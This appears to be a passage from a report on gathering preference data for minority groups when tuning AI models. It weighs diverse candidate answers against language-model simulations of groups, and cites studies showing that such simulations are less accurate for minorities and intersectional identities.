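The diverse answers gave the best result in 31 of 32 cases, across four values, four training methods and two model sizes. Using the same judge for labelling and testing isolates the effect of the candidate answers but removes the inconsistency of real annotators, so a human minority would probably gain less.

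The method helps only if the candidates differ in the way that matters to the group. A model instructed to represent diverse values may produce four answers of equal length, in which case annotators who prefer short answers can't express that preference. A developer who suspects such a preference can ask for both short and long answers. The test set should still include some ordinary answers, because accuracy on deliberately contrasting ones may not carry over to the tuned model's own answers, which will differ less.

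### Language models that imitate a group

Describing the group to a language model and having the model make the comparisons would be much cheaper, and it would avoid screening and annotator fatigue. But the evidence so far suggests that these imitations are least reliable for the groups that are hardest to recruit.

*SimBench* (2025) tests how well language models reproduce human answers, and compares simulations of the general population with those of particular groups on the same questions. Scores fell by 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious they were, 5.0 for political groups and 4.8 for religious affiliations. The drop may be smaller where groups differ less, according to the paper, but a developer who wants a separate reward for a minority is interested in cases where groups differ.

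The errors are also uneven across groups. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared small models from Meta and Alibaba with human annotators who had judged offensive content. On three datasets, the models agreed least with men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa and most with women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. On a fourth, the pattern varied by model.

Giving a model a description of the demographic group it should imitate can widen such gaps. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), these descriptions improved the match for the groups that the models already matched best and worsened it for the rest. The study covers three English-language tasks from one collection of annotations, and it had fewer annotations from minority groups to compare against. It concludes that developers shouldn't use demographic descriptions as a substitute for recruiting annotators.

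People who share a particular combination of attributes are hard to recruit, and they are also hard to imitate with a language model. According to *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard, 2026), models are limited to one or two dimensions of identity. If so, a model given someone's age, gender, religion and region would produce an imitation that reflects only some of them.

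More training can improve the imitation, but general text about a group's culture seems to help little. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) trained models further on text in particular languages, which raised their accuracy for the corresponding countries by only about 1.6 per cent on average, with no gain or a loss on some questions. In *CommunityBench* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model trained on data about communities' own preferences simulated people better than prompts with demographic details did, but this training requires the community data that the developer was short of.

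If simulated comparisons lean towards the majority's answers, generating more of them won't correct the bias. The developer needs comparisons from real members to detect it, so they must still collect the 400 for testing. At best, simulation replaces the 3,000 comparisons for training and cuts the number of people to screen from about 5,700 to about 700.

A safer use of the imitation is to select which pairs real members of the group judge. It can screen thousands of candidate pairs for those on which the group and the majority seem likely to disagree. If it is wrong about a pair, the developer wastes one 80-cent comparison but doesn't train on a false preference. Some pairs should still be chosen at random, because an imitation that predicts the group's preferences badly will miss some disagreements.
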